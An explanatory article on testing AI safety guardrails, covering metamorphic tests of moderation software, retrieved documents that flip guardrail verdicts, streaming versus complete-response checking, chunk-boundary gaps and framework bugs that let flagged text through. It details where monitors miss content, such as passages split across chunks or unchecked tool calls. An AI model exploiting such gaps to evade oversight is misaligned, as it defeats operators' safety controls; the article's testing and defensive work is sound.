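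Repeating a test shows whether a difference is stable, but not whether the relation was valid. If a transformation has changed the meaning of a question, a good model's answer will differ from its answer to the original question on every run. Of the false alarms with this cause, 46% failed in all ten runs, a higher share than for real errors. False alarms that came from comparing the outputs mostly disappeared on some runs, and at most 11% of any such kind failed in all ten. Real errors can also disappear on some runs, because the models' outputs are partly random.

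Even a genuine failure may be hard to fix. *From Untestable to Testable*, a 2026 column by one of the three researchers, notes that a failing test of ordinary software usually leads to a specific piece of code, while the cause of a language model's error may lie in billions of parameters. The column suggests starting with five to ten relations suited to the system and watching whether the failure rate rises after a change. This works even with some false alarms, as long as their number stays about the same.

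### Testing content moderation

Content moderation software, which social media companies use to detect abuse, pornography and spam, does nearly the same job as a guardrail. Researchers led by Wenxuan Wang have tested such software for text, images and sound. In each case they studied how real users disguise harmful posts, then turned the disguises into metamorphic relations. Every relation requires that if the software flags the original post, it also flags the disguised version.

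*MTTM* (Wang, Huang et al., 2023) examined 2,000 messages and found 121 that were harmful and deliberately disguised. From these it derived relations that alter characters, words or whole sentences, in English and Chinese. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang et al., 2023) did the same for text inside pictures. Its tool, OASIS, changes the lettering, the layout or the whole picture. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) introduced the most recent tool, MTAM, which alters the sound signal, in simple or combined ways, or the pronunciation and fluency of the speech.

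The studies measure success by the error-finding rate, which is the share of disguised versions that the software wrongly passes as harmless.

| Tool | Material | Relations | Products tested | Error-finding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTM (2023) | Text | 11 | Google, Baidu, Huawei | Up to 83.9%, 51% and 82.5% |
| OASIS (2023) | Text in images | 21 | Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent | Up to 100% |
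| MTAM (2025) | Audio | 14 | Gladia, AssemblyAI, Baidu, Nextdata, Tencent | On average 38.6%, 18.3%, 35.1%, 16.7% and 51.1% |

The 2023 figures are maxima, so they can't be compared directly with the audio results. The audio figures are described as maxima in the study's abstract but as averages in its results section, and the rates for single relations range from 0% to 100%. The products tested in 2023 may have changed in the years since. None of the figures is an estimate of how often moderation fails on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose disguises that people use to get past it.

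The rates also leave out harmful material that a product misses even when it is undisguised. Before altering the audio clips, the team removed those that the software already judged harmless. For Tencent, this left only 33 of 100 spam clips. This type of metamorphic test can show that a classifier's correct verdicts are fragile, but harmful material that the classifier misses in both versions will pass the test.

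Retraining on disguised examples fixed some of the weaknesses. An academic text model's error-finding rate fell to between 0% and 5.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the original test set, and an image model's rate fell from 100% to 6%. These tests used the same kinds of disguise as the retraining, so the models may still be vulnerable to new ones.

Changing the text in this way tests the classifier, whereas changing the mode tests the software around it.

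### Harmless documents that change verdicts

A guardrail's verdict can also change when the text it is judging stays the same. Many AI systems look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A guardrail may then receive the documents together with the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the added documents change the guardrail's verdict.

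They tested five models as guardrails: three versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this use, and two open models from OpenAI, which the team prompted to act as guardrails. All ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. Each model judged 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia. For output guardrails, the team kept the response identical and varied only whether the accompanying question included the passages. They measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changed.

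Input guardrails changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average (3% to 24%, depending on the model), and output guardrails in 8.4% (5% to 15%). Among input guardrails, 72% of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Output guardrails had no correct verdicts established in advance, so the team checked 150 of their changes by hand and found that 64% were errors of this kind.

She and colleagues then varied the documents. A single passage changed many verdicts, and adding more passages raised the flip rate only a little. When OpenAI's smaller model served as an output guardrail, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Random passages unrelated to the question also caused flips. For four of the five output guardrails, the flip rate was 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points lower with random passages than with related ones. For input guardrails the effect of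 relevance varied, and Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict more often with random passages than with related ones.

The direction of the flips suggests that encyclopedia text pushes guardrails towards "safe" whatever the question, which causes errors when the question is harmful. On 1,569 harmless questions, many of which look dangerous, input guardrails changed their verdicts in about 14% of cases, and most of those changes were corrections. Asking a model to reason for longer reduced the flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points for input guardrails and 1.5 for output guardrails. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents lowered the rate for most of them, but for four of the five input guardrails it increased the share of flips that were errors.

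One execution mode may send a guardrail the response together with the user's question and the retrieved documents, while another sends only the response. The user would see the same response in both modes, but the guardrail would judge different inputs. If its verdicts differ, the tester has found two problems: the wrapper is inconsistent about what it passes on, and the classifier is sensitive to material that should not matter.

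### Does the change preserve the meaning?

A metamorphic test is only as reliable as the relation it assumes. Cho and colleagues note that the rule x² = (−x)² cannot produce a false alarm, because −x is exactly the input the relation requires and two numbers are either equal or not. Orion's relation is nearly as reliable because Orion records which statements ran. But nobody can write a procedure for rewording text that is certain to preserve its meaning. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44% of the test cases from leading tools for testing language software were false alarms, with altered meaning or faulty grammar.

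One remedy is to ask people. In the audio study, three annotators rated whether a sample of altered clips was still harmful, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 4.91, which is good evidence that the relation held for that sample. But human review is expensive, and the main attraction of the method was that people wouldn't have to judge every test.

Review also can't settle every case, because people may disagree about what a guardrail should take into account. She and her colleagues assume that a harmless document should never affect the verdict on a question. This is reasonable for a general-purpose guardrail, and their count of right and wrong verdicts supports it. Someone could object that context sometimes matters. A question about the lethal dose of a drug reads differently next to a page from a veterinary manual, so a guardrail that changes its verdict because of the manual might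 be working correctly, and the flip would then not be an error.

Changing how a response is delivered avoids most of this difficulty. Let f(x, m) be the verdict on a recorded response x in mode m. The relation to test is

f(x, m₁) = f(x, m₂).

The transformation replaces m₁ with m₂ and leaves x unchanged. Because the text is identical in both runs, annotators don't have to confirm that it means the same thing or that a harmful text is still harmful. In this respect the test is closer to swapping x for −x than to paraphrasing a sentence. This advantage depends on using a recorded response, since a model may word a new one differently.

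Testers may still dispute whether the two modes should give the same verdict, since vendors make some differences on purpose. That is easier to settle than a question of meaning, because a tester can check what the vendor promised and what the guardrail received. Metamorphic relations designed for a safety wrapper can account for these differences from the start.

Repeated runs are also more informative here. In the language-model study, the false alarms that most often persisted through ten runs came from transformations that had changed the meaning, which a change of delivery cannot do. If the same recorded response gets one verdict as a stream and another as a complete response in all ten runs, the discrepancy is unlikely to be chance and is probably due to either a documented difference between the modes or a bug.

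## How streamed responses, complete responses and batch jobs are checked

A tester who replays a response in two modes needs to know what each mode guarantees. Streamed and complete responses differ in how much text a guardrail has when it returns a verdict, and in how much the user has read by then. Most products use one of four designs, and some vendors offer several.

### Four designs

Suppose a bank's assistant writes a ten-sentence reply, and the sixth sentence contains another customer's phone number.

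In the strictest design, the wrapper waits for all ten sentences, runs the output guardrails on them, and sends the reply only if it passes every check. If a guardrail finds the phone number, the user has not seen any of the reply. OpenAI's Guardrails library works this way by default, as does NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, according to the company's *Stream Smarter and Safer*. The drawback is the wait, which grows with the length of the reply.

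A wrapper can shorten the wait by collecting a chunk of the reply, checking it and sending it on before collecting the next. If a chunk fails, for example because it contains a phone number, the user keeps the chunks that passed, perhaps the first five sentences, but never gets the number. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes this as the default for streams in Azure OpenAI, the company's service for running OpenAI's models. Amazon's Bedrock also does this by default, in what AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls synchronous mode.

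Other wrappers send the text at once and check it in parallel. By the time a guardrail finds the phone number, the user has probably read it, and the wrapper can only stop the rest of the reply. OpenAI's library runs output checks this way when a developer turns streaming on, though input checks still finish before the reply starts. Azure and Bedrock offer parallel checking as an option, which both call asynchronous. In NeMo Guardrails, a setting named "stream_first" has the same effect. When a check fails, the toolkit puts an error message into the stream, and NVIDIA leaves the developer's application to handle the text the user already has.

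Of these vendors, Microsoft gives a limit for the delay, guaranteeing a signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the violation. In its sample of a blocked stream, a user asks for song lyrics, and the filter's last message covers characters 65 to 1,056.

The remaining design checks the reply after the stream has ended, when the user already has all ten sentences. Portkey's gateway does this and reports its findings in an extra message, without blocking anything. By default, a compatibility setting suppresses that message, so the guardrail runs but the application never receives the result.

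TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* states that the company's gateway skips output guardrails on every streamed response because the guardrails need the complete text. The document advises developers who want these checks to turn streaming off.

### One vendor, several designs

How a streamed response is checked can depend on which web address receives the request. *Usage considerations*, a page in a preview version of Cloudflare's documentation, describes two ways to reach the same guardrails. If an application requests a stream through the general REST interface, Cloudflare checks the response and logs the verdict but delivers everything. If the application sends the same request to the gateway's own address, Cloudflare holds the full response, checks it and returns it in one piece instead of streaming it. Cloudflare enforces its checks on prompts at both addresses. A tester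 who compared the two addresses without reading this page would report the difference in responses as a serious bug, even though Cloudflare documents it.

Some kinds of enforcement are impossible once the text has been delivered. Bedrock can mask a phone number in synchronous mode, but AWS warns that asynchronous mode doesn't support masking. The mode can also affect customers' legal position. Microsoft promises customers some protection against copyright claims, but says this may not cover protected material that the asynchronous filter flags only after delivery.

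Streaming doesn't always mean fewer checks, as the streaming-only check against source documents in Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* shows.

Vendors offer the weaker designs because checking takes time. Cloudflare says a typical check takes about 500 milliseconds. A wrapper that paused that long after each of 16 sentences would add eight seconds to the reply.

A wrapper can avoid most of this delay by checking one sentence while the model writes the next. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that releases only checked sentences, and estimates the delay by replaying test responses at different speeds. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing for every check added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. When checking and writing overlapped, only the final check added delay, 36 milliseconds, at speeds of up to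 160 tokens per second. At that speed the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so each earlier check finishes before the next chunk is ready. At 320 tokens per second the model writes chunks faster than the guardrail can check them, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. Engineering can therefore partly reduce the trade-off between speed and safety, at least for a guardrail this fast.

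### What falls between two chunks

When a wrapper checks a reply in chunks, a passage can start in one chunk and end in the next. Most of these wrappers carry some text over from each chunk to the next. NVIDIA's example configuration for NeMo Guardrails uses chunks of 200 tokens and carries 50 over as context. If those 50 count towards the next 200, the guardrail receives tokens 1–200, then 151–350, then 301–500.

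Take a passage of 70 tokens that runs from token 141 to token 210. The first window ends at token 200, so it lacks the last ten tokens of the passage. The next window starts at token 151, so it lacks the first ten. The guardrail never receives the passage whole, although in complete-response mode it would. (The result is the same if the wrapper adds the 50 tokens to 200 new ones, because the second window still starts at token 151.)

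The general rule follows from where the windows begin and end. Let c be the number of tokens carried over, and let one window end at token e. The next window starts at token e − c + 1. A passage is whole in neither if it starts at token e − c or earlier and ends at token e + 1 or later. The shortest such passage has

(e + 1) − (e − c) + 1 = c + 2 tokens.

A guardrail therefore always receives a passage whole if it has at most c + 1 tokens and fits in a window. With 50 tokens carried over, the limit is 51. Tokens 150 to 200 fit in the first window and tokens 151 to 201 in the second, but tokens 150 to 201 fit in neither. NVIDIA says the carried-over text lets the guardrail detect violations that span several chunks. By this arithmetic, that holds in general only for passages of a sentence or two.

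For longer passages, the result depends on their position. In this configuration, a new window starts every 150 tokens, and no single window contains the whole of an L-token passage at L − 51 of the 150 possible starting points. That is 19 starting points (about 13%) for a 70-token passage and 69 (46%) for a 120-token passage. A tester who tries a 70-token passage in only one position will most likely see no difference between the modes.

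The guardrail may still flag a passage it receives in pieces. A phone number is much shorter than 51 tokens, and 60 tokens of a 70-token threat are probably still threatening. Splitting a passage matters more when each part looks harmless on its own. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting made-up claims. It warns that with 128-token chunks, responses arrive faster but the guardrail may miss violations that cross a chunk boundary.

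Complete responses can also be split before a guardrail checks them. Cloudflare divides long prompts and responses into smaller chunks and sends each to the guardrail separately, whether or not the application requested streaming. TrueFoundry's gateway splits oversized text when an outside guardrail provider limits the size of a request. If nothing is carried over from one chunk to the next, any passage of two or more tokens can be split between checks. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a guardrail in complete-response mode receives the whole response at once.

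Checking all the text so far at every step leaves no gaps, but it requires much more processing. *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures* (Chen, 2024) describes how Guardrails AI, a company with an open-source library of checks, used to do this. When chunks A, B and C arrived, the library checked A, then AB, then ABC. For a 2,000-token reply in chunks of 200, this means processing 11,000 tokens (200 + 400 + … + 2,000). NVIDIA's windows would need 13 checks of 200 tokens each, or 2,600 tokens.

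Guardrails AI replaced this design with one in which each check waits until it has enough text. A check for personal details may need one sentence, while a check for politeness may need more to detect sarcasm. Two checks on the same stream can therefore run on different amounts of text, and one that requires the entire output can't return a result until the reply is complete.

### An exact check for patterns

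Simple pattern matching allows a stricter solution. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) studied a production guardrail whose rules each block a reply once two patterns have both appeared in it. Carrying over a fixed number of characters is not enough for such rules. A pattern may require one word, then any amount of text on the same line, then another word, and the text in between can be longer than any fixed overlap.

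Frost's monitor carries over a record of how much of each pattern has already matched, instead of the text itself. Frost proved that, for any text and any way of dividing it, the monitor's decision before each release is the same as if it had searched all the text so far. He then tested the software by comparing versions, much as compiler developers do. Two implementations in different programming languages and a full search of the accumulated text produced the same decisions in about 202,000 cases, each a text divided in a particular way. The software can also run both the monitor's search and the full search in production and block the reply if their decisions differ.

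The proof covers a narrow set of patterns, and Frost doesn't claim that they catch all harmful text. It also compares the monitor with a search of the text so far, which can differ from a search of the finished reply. For example, a rule might block any reply that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. The reply "color shapes" should pass, because "shapes" is a different word. But if a chunk ends after "shape", the monitor finds both words and blocks the reply. If the chunk ends elsewhere, the same reply passes. Both results follow Frost's specification, so even an exact monitor can give a tester false alarms when the same text is split differently.

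### Why part of a text can get a different verdict

Classifiers have a similar problem, because the start of a reply may not show whether the rest will be safe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins to explain what someone would need to make a chemical compound. It could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A streaming guardrail that blocks the opening will interrupt some legitimate lessons, and one that waits may recognise a procedure as unsafe only after the user has received part of it. Neither error arises when the guardrail receives only complete text.

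The first error becomes more likely with every check, because one unsafe verdict is enough to stop the stream. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the text so far at each check, with xₙ the complete reply, and let v be 1 if a classifier flags a text and 0 if not. The verdicts are then

- complete response: v(xₙ)
- stream: the largest of v(x₁), v(x₂), …, v(xₙ).

If the same classifier checks all the text so far at each step of a stream, including once at the end, it should block any streamed response that it would block when complete. An exception indicates a bug or random variation. This rule doesn't apply to checks that see only a limited window of the stream, since they can miss a problem that is apparent only in the full text. The classifier may also block a stream but allow the same response when complete, because the opening can be misleading on its own.

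Yu and colleagues measured the effect of such openings by testing WildGuard, a classifier designed for complete responses, on their own collection of conversations, many of which include the model's reasoning. It scored 95.4 out of 100 on complete responses. When they ran it on the growing text after each sentence, it wrongly flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point. A classifier that works well on complete responses can therefore produce many false alarms on partial text, even when the wrapper has no faults.

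*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to missing context. For example, a streaming guardrail may stop a text about preventing overdoses when it reaches the word "overdose". The paper compares two small classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard family. On harmless requests about sensitive topics, the streaming version wrongly blocked 28% on average and the complete-response version 17%. But on disguised harmful requests, 17% of attacks succeeded against the streaming version and 30% against the complete-response version. The streaming version may have been stricter overall, so the comparison doesn't prove that missing context caused the errors.

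Their remedy gives better evidence. When the streaming classifier flags a token, a second step predicts how the text will continue and reasons about the whole text before the system blocks anything. This cut wrongful blocks from 29% to 7%, while attacks succeeded about as often as before. The extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement.

Designers also disagree about what a verdict on partial text should mean. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard learned to flag the first token at which the text is already unsafe. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained their guardrail, StreamGuard, to forecast instead. For each opening x₁ they sampled M possible continuations, had another classifier score each finished text from 0 to 1, and used the average as the target:

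risk(x₁) = (score₁ + … + score_M) / M.

A tester comparing Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard can find disagreements even when both guardrails work as designed. For example, if a response opens by announcing weapon-making instructions but hasn't given any yet, the opening is safe by Qwen3Guard's definition but high-risk by StreamGuard's if most continuations would be harmful.

### How well streaming classifiers score

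Qwen3Guard allows a fairly direct comparison, because the team built a complete-response version and a streaming version in the same three sizes. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests both on the same benchmarks, which are sets of texts with known labels. It measures performance by the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags:

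F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table gives average scores on English text, multiplied by 100. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Size | Prompts, complete-response version | Prompts, streaming version | Responses, complete-response version | Responses, streaming version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
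| 8 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 81.1 |

The streaming version scores two to three points lower on responses. The Qwen team attributes this to the streaming version's simpler design as well as to partial context. The scores for prompts support that explanation, because the largest streaming version still scores 1.7 points lower on prompts, which both versions receive whole. Part of the difference on responses is therefore probably unrelated to streaming itself.

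These averages use the strict or loose setting, whichever works better on each benchmark. Kavumba and colleagues, who used the strict setting throughout and one fewer benchmark, report 83.6 and 80.4 for the largest versions. Their StreamGuard reached 81.9 on the same six benchmarks. They trained it on scores from Qwen3Guard, so the two may share some mistakes.

HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, is a streaming classifier with only 0.8 billion parameters. It scored 83.6 on those benchmarks, as high as Qwen3Guard's largest complete-response version, so by this measure streaming no longer requires a less accurate classifier. Lenin and colleagues tuned its decision rule partly on the same benchmarks, but it still scored 83.3 on the halves they set aside.

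Average scores don't show how often two classifiers disagree. If each misclassifies 15 of 100 texts, they may misclassify the same 15 and never disagree, or different ones and disagree on 30. An operator who uses one version of Qwen3Guard for streams and the other for complete responses should expect many disagreements that aren't caused by bugs in the wrapper.

The benchmarks may also be too easy for streaming classifiers. In the first set of responses used to train HaloGuard, only 2.2% of the unsafe ones had any safe text before the harmful part. A classifier can do well on such data by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. When Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, their first version judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They added about 106,000 training responses designed to correct this, including many that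 turn harmful partway through. Because changing the prompt alone may change the verdict, a tester who replays a recorded response should send the original prompt with it.

### How late the warning comes

F1 scores don't show when a streaming guardrail reacts, so the Qwen team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. In about 86% of them, the first token the streaming classifier flagged was in the marked sentence. Responses that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the classifier detected the problem within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

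Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses and counted a warning as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence. StreamGuard was on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5%, and gave no warning in 4.9%. The largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard, on its strict setting, was on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. But in 91% of the responses the marked sentence was the first, so the test contains few long replies that start out harmless and turn dangerous near the end.

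SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. Because SentGuard checks each sentence before showing it, the user wouldn't see the sentence that triggered the block. If it showed sentences while checking them, the user would see more unsafe text at the same accuracy, so what the user sees depends on both the classifier's delay and the wrapper's design.

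Some rules for avoiding false alarms create differences between modes. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, so that a single odd token doesn't stop the stream. This means it can't flag a one-token reply, such as a wrong "Yes" to someone who asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. HaloGuard stops when two tokens in a row have an unsafe probability of at least 0.70, but also when a single token reaches 0.975. Lenin and colleagues insisted on a rule that works for very short replies, and noted that this weakness barely affects average scores because benchmarks contain few such replies.

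Turning on blocking shouldn't change the verdicts a guardrail gives before it blocks. *ADTGuard* (2026), which presents another classifier that checks every token before release, includes a small test of this. For each of two prompts, the researchers ran the model without a guardrail, with monitoring only, and with blocking. The model wrote the same text in the first two runs. The blocking run had the same text and risk scores as the monitored run until it stopped. The researchers chose both prompts to show the system working well, so the test shows only that this consistency is possible when random word choice is turned off.

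### Batch jobs

Because no one is waiting to read a batch job's output as it is generated, the provider can finish each response and check all of it before the customer collects the results. Batch jobs should therefore normally get the same verdicts as complete-response mode. Lenin and colleagues consider checking after generation suitable for auditing text in bulk, but not for live conversation.

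A provider's own filters can cover batch jobs, as Anthropic's do, but a developer's guardrails are less certain to run. A wrapper built to intercept one live request and its reply may handle a batch job only as a file going out and another coming back hours later. Unless it opens both files and passes each item to the guardrails, it will check nothing and report no error. The four Bedrock operations that AWS lists as supporting guardrails also handle live requests, so an operator who relies on them should confirm separately whether guardrails run on batch jobs. A simple way to test this is to put a canary in one request of a job.

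A filter update during a batch job can also cause false alarms. A tester can reduce this risk by rechecking the job's recorded results as complete responses on the day they arrive.

### Which differences would be bugs

A tester can use vendors' design descriptions to sort many differences in advance. The table compares each streaming design with a complete response under the same policy.

| Streaming design | Difference to expect | Probable bug |
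|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply (Cloudflare's gateway address) | The reply arrives in one piece | The verdict differs, or text goes out before it |
| Release checked chunks (Azure and Bedrock by default) | The user keeps earlier chunks, and split passages or unfinished sentences may get a different verdict | The user receives the chunk that failed |
| Check in parallel (OpenAI's library, and Azure and Bedrock as an option) | The user sees some violating text, and Bedrock doesn't mask personal details | The stream continues after a blocking verdict, or Azure's signal comes later than promised |
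| Check after the stream (Portkey, and Cloudflare's REST interface) | The user receives everything | The verdict differs, or no check ran |
| No check on streams (TrueFoundry) | No output verdict exists | Output checks are also missing with streaming off |

When a chunked stream and a complete response get different verdicts, the table isn't enough to identify the cause, so the tester has to compare the exact text that the guardrail received in each mode. If the texts differ, the cause may be a documented limit such as the chunk size, or a wrapper that drops or rearranges text. If they are identical, the chunk boundaries can't be the cause, and the remaining possible causes are the classifier's settings, random variation and the code that handles the verdict. Frameworks have had bugs in that code, including some that let text through after a guardrail had correctly flagged it.

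## Framework bugs that stop a positive check from blocking

In spring 2026, LiteLLM's developers fixed two bugs in the gateway software that let replies bypass guardrails in complete-response mode, even though the same guardrails worked on streams. An operator who had turned streaming off for safety could have lost protection as a result.

### A wrong label and a missing name

A wrapper that sends text to Amazon's Bedrock for checking must label it as input or output, because an operator can set different rules for each. Suppose the bank lets customers type people's names into a question but blocks any reply that contains one. LiteLLM sent complete replies to Bedrock labeled as input. In the pull request (a proposed change to shared code) *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses*, the contributor shivamrawat1 traced this to a function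 that always used the label "INPUT".

Suppose a non-streamed reply contains another customer's name. LiteLLM passes the full text to the function, which sends it to Bedrock labeled as customer input. Bedrock applies the input rules, which allow names, and reports no violation, so LiteLLM delivers the reply. Nothing crashes, and Bedrock's verdict is correct for the label it received. Streamed replies took a different code path, which labeled them correctly. LiteLLM's *v1.83.14* release notes, dated 27 April 2026, list the fix.

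A tester could compare the two modes and still miss this bug. If the test reply contained something that the bank forbids as both input and output, such as a threat, Bedrock would block it under either label, and both modes would give the same result. The reply exposes the bug only if it contains something that the rules allow as input but forbid as output.

The other bug, mentioned earlier, affected guardrails that an operator attaches to one particular model. Each request carries a list of guardrails to run, and LiteLLM has to add the model's own guardrail to that list from the model's settings. The code for streams did this, but the code for complete responses did not, as michelligabriele (2026) explained in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*. LiteLLM therefore didn't find the guardrail on the list when it checked a complete response, and skipped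 it without reporting an error. A five-line fix added the missing step, and LiteLLM's release notes of 4 April, *v1.83.3-stable*, include it.

The guardrail did run on complete responses if the request named it. A developer trying out a new guardrail might name it in a request, see it block a test message, and wrongly conclude that it protected everyone who used the model.

The repair refers to a user's report that guardrails set for a model do not take effect. An earlier fix had covered only the checks that run before the model call, and a later release, LiteLLM *v1.87.4*, changes those checks again, so this feature has needed at least three repairs.

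Part of the reason is that LiteLLM handles streamed and non-streamed responses in separate code. In January 2025, *Support post-call guards for stream and non-stream responses* (Bin, 2025) added a function for guardrails that check streamed responses. The default version passes on every piece of the response unchanged, so it checks nothing unless the guardrail's developer replaces it. Because the code is separate, developers have to make many changes twice and can forget one of them.

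The fix for complete responses came with ten tests, eight for the copying step and two for the complete-response code. These tests should catch the same bug if it returns, but they don't compare the two modes, so they would not catch a new step that a developer adds to only one mode.

The two sets of release notes also list smaller fixes that affect only streams. One makes LiteLLM log guardrail results for streamed replies. Before that, a tester comparing the logs might have found a verdict for the complete response but none for the stream, although the guardrail had run on both. Another fix makes LiteLLM return code 400 (rejected request) instead of 500 (server fault) when Google's Model Armor blocks a stream. The block already worked, but an automated comparison that counted server faults as failed runs could have discarded the result.

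### Testing a repair before and after

*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) collects 18 cases in which a framework kept running while a safety check missed something it should have caught, or caught it to no effect. The clearest example is from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, which includes a guardrail that searches text for patterns the operator has forbidden. In Liao's test, the guardrail found the pattern and returned a result containing "is_match=true", but the toolkit still delivered the text.

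The fault was in the step between verdict and enforcement. NeMo has to convert each guardrail's result into a decision to block or allow, and NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* gives the default rule for guardrails that come without a conversion of their own:

- If the result is true or false, "true" means allowed.
- If the result is a number, the toolkit blocks anything below 0.5.
- Any other result counts as allowed.

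The pattern guardrail returns a record with named fields rather than a boolean or a number, so the last rule probably explains the miss. A plain "true" for "match found" would also have passed, because the default rule treats "true" as "allowed". A risk score of 0.9 would have passed too.

The repaired version includes a conversion for this guardrail, which NVIDIA describes as returning "blocked" when a pattern matches. NVIDIA later removed the default rules. According to its *Release Notes*, a guardrail must now return an explicit outcome, and code that still supplies a conversion gets an error.

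To confirm each case, Liao used what the study calls a canary contract, which has five fields:

1. *Version pair*: the version just before a repair and the repaired version.
2. *Boundary*: evidence that the check was supposed to cover this material already.
3. *Canary*: a marker placed only in the part of the system that the repair changed.
4. *Visibility check*: whether the guardrail saw the canary.
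5. *Decision check*: whether the system acted on it.

The canary might be a forbidden tool name, a made-up password or a word that matches a pattern. Its position matters more than its wording. If it also appears somewhere the guardrail has always checked, the guardrail will catch it there in both versions and the test will show no difference. An ordinary test prompt that repeats the forbidden material in every field can fail for this reason.

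A case counts only if the old version runs normally and misses the canary, and the new version catches it. Liao excluded old versions that crashed or blocked the request when something went wrong, because neither lets material through silently.

The boundary field distinguishes bugs from features that nobody had built yet. The main evidence of what the check should cover was an existing test in eight cases, a discussion among developers in five, the documentation or configuration in four, and the behaviour of an equivalent part of the system in one. Even so, only nine of the 18 cases are clearly bugs in a working check, because the check already applied to the affected material. In eight others, the framework had begun to accept a new kind of material that the existing policy did not yet cover. An operator may care little about this distinction, since the material gets through either way.

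Liao also checked whether simpler tests would have been enough in five of the cases. Ordinary tests of whether the application worked passed in all five, despite the failures. Checking only whether the canary reached the guardrail missed the failures in NeMo and in Haystack, a framework for building AI applications, because both occurred after detection.

### Where the evidence gets lost

Liao sorts the cases into four families according to the first link that broke between the evidence and the decision.

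| Family | What goes wrong | Cases | Cases where the check already applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is attached to a different object from the one the check reads | 5 | 2 |
| Adapter | Nothing turns a positive result into an action | 5 | 4 |
| Authority | The check relies on the wrong one of two descriptions | 4 | 3 |
| Surface | The material arrives by a new route that the check doesn't cover | 4 | 0 |

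The carrier example comes from Invariant, which checks the actions of AI agents against a policy. Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program, such as one that sends an e-mail. Invariant's analyser detected a forbidden tool call inside a larger message, but the framework had marked the message as pending, not the call inside it. A later step kept only findings about pending actions, so it discarded this finding.

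NeMo's pattern guardrail is the adapter example. The LiteLLM bug with the missing name is harder to classify, because the guardrail never ran and so produced no positive result. Liao's families also cover this kind of bug, since in six of the 18 cases the framework failed to invoke, connect or update a mechanism.

Authority failures occur when a framework describes one event in two places. A model's response may contain a harmless sentence in its text field and a forbidden tool call in a structured field. A check that reads only the text passes the response. Similarly, when a framework runs an internal copy of an agent, a check may read the copy's identity instead of the public one that the policy refers to.

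Surface failures come from new features. For example, a guardrail may read the user's text from the "messages" field, while a newer request format puts it in "input". The guardrail then receives empty text and approves it. Images and pieces of a stream can also go unchecked if the framework assembles them only after the check has run.

A vendor may document a gap of this kind. Bedrock's checking interface has no category for tool calls, so by default LiteLLM sends it only message text and tool results. A forbidden instruction inside a tool call therefore goes unchecked unless the operator turns on a separate setting that makes LiteLLM send tool calls to Bedrock as ordinary text, for both streamed and complete responses.

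### How far the failures reached

In 14 of the 18 cases, the failure affected enforcement. Five of these let through content that the repaired version blocks, filters or rewrites. In three, the system continued when it should have interrupted a tool or routed the decision elsewhere, for example to a person. In the other six, an enforcement mechanism didn't run or didn't pick up a change, such as a new rule. In three of the remaining four cases, evidence didn't reach an evaluator or a safety prompt, and in the fourth, it didn't reach a monitoring channel.

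Liao also rates the evidence for each of the 14. Seven showed a built-in action failing, six showed the failure at an enforcement point that an operator must configure, and one showed it only through a simulated component.

The cases come from 11 groups of projects, and six involve code in languages other than Python, so the problem isn't limited to one team's habits. LiteLLM contributed the most, with four cases in four different parts of its code. A study like this will find more cases in a popular open project that fixes its bugs in public, so LiteLLM's count doesn't show that it is the least reliable framework.

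Liao used several controls to check that the method doesn't confirm whatever it examines. Liao reviewed 195 promising pull requests and bug reports and advanced nine new candidates. None of 55 randomly chosen merged changes met the conditions, nor did any of eight changes that had looked especially risky. Liao then fixed the rules before applying them to 300 recently closed pull requests. A search for relevant terms narrowed these to 27. Of those, Liao confirmed one new case, excluded 23, and was still trying to reproduce three.

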